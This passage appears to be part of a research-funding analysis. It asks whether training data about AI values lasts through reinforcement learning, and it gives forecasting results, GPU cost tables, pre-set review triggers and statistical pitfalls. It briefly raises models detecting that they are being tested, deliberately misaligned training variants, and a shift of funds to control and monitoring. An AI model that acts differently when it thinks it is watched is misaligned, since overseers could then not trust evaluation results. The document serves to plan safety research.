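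Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did the closest existing work, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models to show one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast those changes from a description of the experiment. For supervised fine-tuning, its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results. The changes in other models given the same fine-tuning predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

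This suggests adding a third kind of forecaster, a smaller model trained on the same data. Reading about a corpus may reveal much less than training on it. The small model also needs the same kind of post-training as the large one, because the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and RL correlated at only 0.42. For the same reason, a team can't save money by replacing RL with fine-tuning in the main experiment.

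Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and studied late training, not early documents. They also had no forecasters without information about the training, so they didn't measure how much that information helps.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes an automatic method that forecasts behaviour changes from a fine-tuning dataset before anyone trains on it. In one case, the method predicted that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would show an unintended behaviour 23% of the time, while checks based on keywords or meaning predicted 0%. The actual rate was 63%, so the method got the direction right but would have been a poor guide to the size of the risk. On two smaller models, the method took about a tenth to a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning.

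### What the experiments would cost

Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, last updated in November, puts the on-demand price of one H100 at $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's price for reserved blocks at $5.97. The November median in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* is $1.60, but it covers a group of chips that includes the older A100.

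The table uses $3.39 and $5.97. The RL costs may be too low because those runs used H200s, a newer chip that probably costs more.

| Work | GPU-hours | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models | 20,000 | $68,000 | $119,000 |
| 36 chess runs of 2,000 RL steps, with 50-million-parameter models | 5,760 | $20,000 | $34,000 |
| One RL run of 64 steps, 31 billion parameters | 680 | $2,300 | $4,100 |
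| The same for 640 steps | 6,800 | $23,000 | $41,000 |
| The same for 6,400 steps | 68,000 | $231,000 | $408,000 |

The last three rows are based on a coding experiment in which Baines and colleagues used eight H200s for about 80 minutes per step. Their software may have been slow, and a commercial run would use far more attempts per step, so the true cost of a comparable run could be several times lower or higher.

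If the cost of RL rises in proportion to model size, training seven of Tice and colleagues' released models for 640 RL steps each would cost about $36,000 at the lower price. The seven could be the ordinary model plus an aligned and a misaligned version for each of the three insertion points.

The full experiment needs three histories, with three runs of each at 7 billion parameters, three at 31 billion and one at 120 billion. Running them all for 6,400 steps would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $5 million to $9 million before salaries. At 80 minutes a step, 6,400 steps would take almost a year, so the team would need many more GPUs for each run.

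If the experiment is 80% reliable, it is worth 7.4% of the budget it informs. It therefore pays for itself if the funders using it have a combined budget of at least $70 million to $125 million to divide. At 70% reliability, they would need roughly twice as much. Coefficient Giving spends far more than either amount. A funder with $5 million should instead pay for a forecasting study or the runs on released models.

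Prices can change before the experiment starts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices earlier in 2026. A funder can update the estimate at each review using the company's hourly index of these prices, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

### Review rules fixed in advance

A funder can review the division in April 2027, when results from the cheaper designs could be ready, and in October 2027 for the main experiment. It can review the division again at the end of 2028, when it can compare the results with the RL that companies then use. Between those dates, it should review the division only if a laboratory publishes how much models with two different training histories still differ in behaviour after commercial RL.

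These rules start from p = 0.5 and a 38% share for data work. The thresholds are judgements, and another funder could reasonably choose different ones.

| Trigger | Change |
|---|---|
| On unfamiliar agent tests, the largest model keeps at least half of its first gap after 6,400 steps | Raise data work to 62% |
| The two largest models keep less than a fifth of it | Cut data work to 12% |
| Knowing the corpus cuts forecasters' squared error by at least 10% over 200 or more questions | Raise data work to 55% |
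| It cuts the error by less than 2% | Cut data work to 20% |
| In two model families, extra fine-tuning examples match the documents at equal cost | Cut data work to 16% |
| Leading models mention being tested in over half of samples in three independent sets of tests | Keep the split, but move a quarter of the money for evaluations to control and monitoring of actions |
| With search on, a filtered model does as well as an unfiltered one on dangerous tasks | Stop funding filters for products that include search |

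The first two rules are based on the main experiment being 80% reliable, and the next two on the forecasting study being 70% reliable. If both supported persistence and were independent, p would rise to about 0.9 and the share to 68%. A result between two thresholds does not change the split. Neither does a missed deadline, because an unfinished experiment is not evidence of washing out. When a share falls, the funder should honour existing grants and apply the change to new ones.

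### Three errors to guard against

#### Treating one null result as general

OpenAI's mostly negative result came from a single set of synthetic documents. Suppose that one dataset in three is good enough to show an effect if history stays predictive, and that a null result is 95% likely if it doesn't. One null result then lowers p from 0.5 to 0.41 and the share for data work from 38% to 30%. Five independent null results would lower the share to about 8%, so a funder should want several datasets before closing a programme.

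More of the same data isn't a substitute for variety. When Baines and colleagues increased the charter documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens, the model that had seen 2% contrary examples followed the charter 17% of the time instead of 13%.

#### Treating small models as settling the question

Baines and colleagues also tried a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. None of the amounts of midtraining they tested, up to 50 million tokens, affected its behaviour. A team that tested only this model would have concluded that midtraining documents do nothing, but they clearly changed the behaviour of larger models. Encouraging results from small models are no safer to extrapolate, so the rules for the main experiment refer to the largest models.

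#### Moving the trigger afterwards

The 50% threshold is arbitrary, so any debate about it should happen before the experiment. Otherwise, if the largest model keeps 45% of its gap, supporters of data work will object to the threshold after seeing the result. The funder should also name the main test in advance and treat the others as background. With twelve independent tests and no real difference between two models, there is a 46% chance that at least one test shows a difference at the usual 5% level.

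Researchers can still fix real faults in a test if they look for them early. In the first version of the dispatch task, the charter sometimes didn't settle the choice. Models then fell back on the cheapest option, so the two motives led to the same choice. Baines and colleagues found the problem by testing a midtrained model, and they recommend registering simple checks in advance. A funder can require models to pass those checks before the expensive RL runs, and freeze the triggers once they do.
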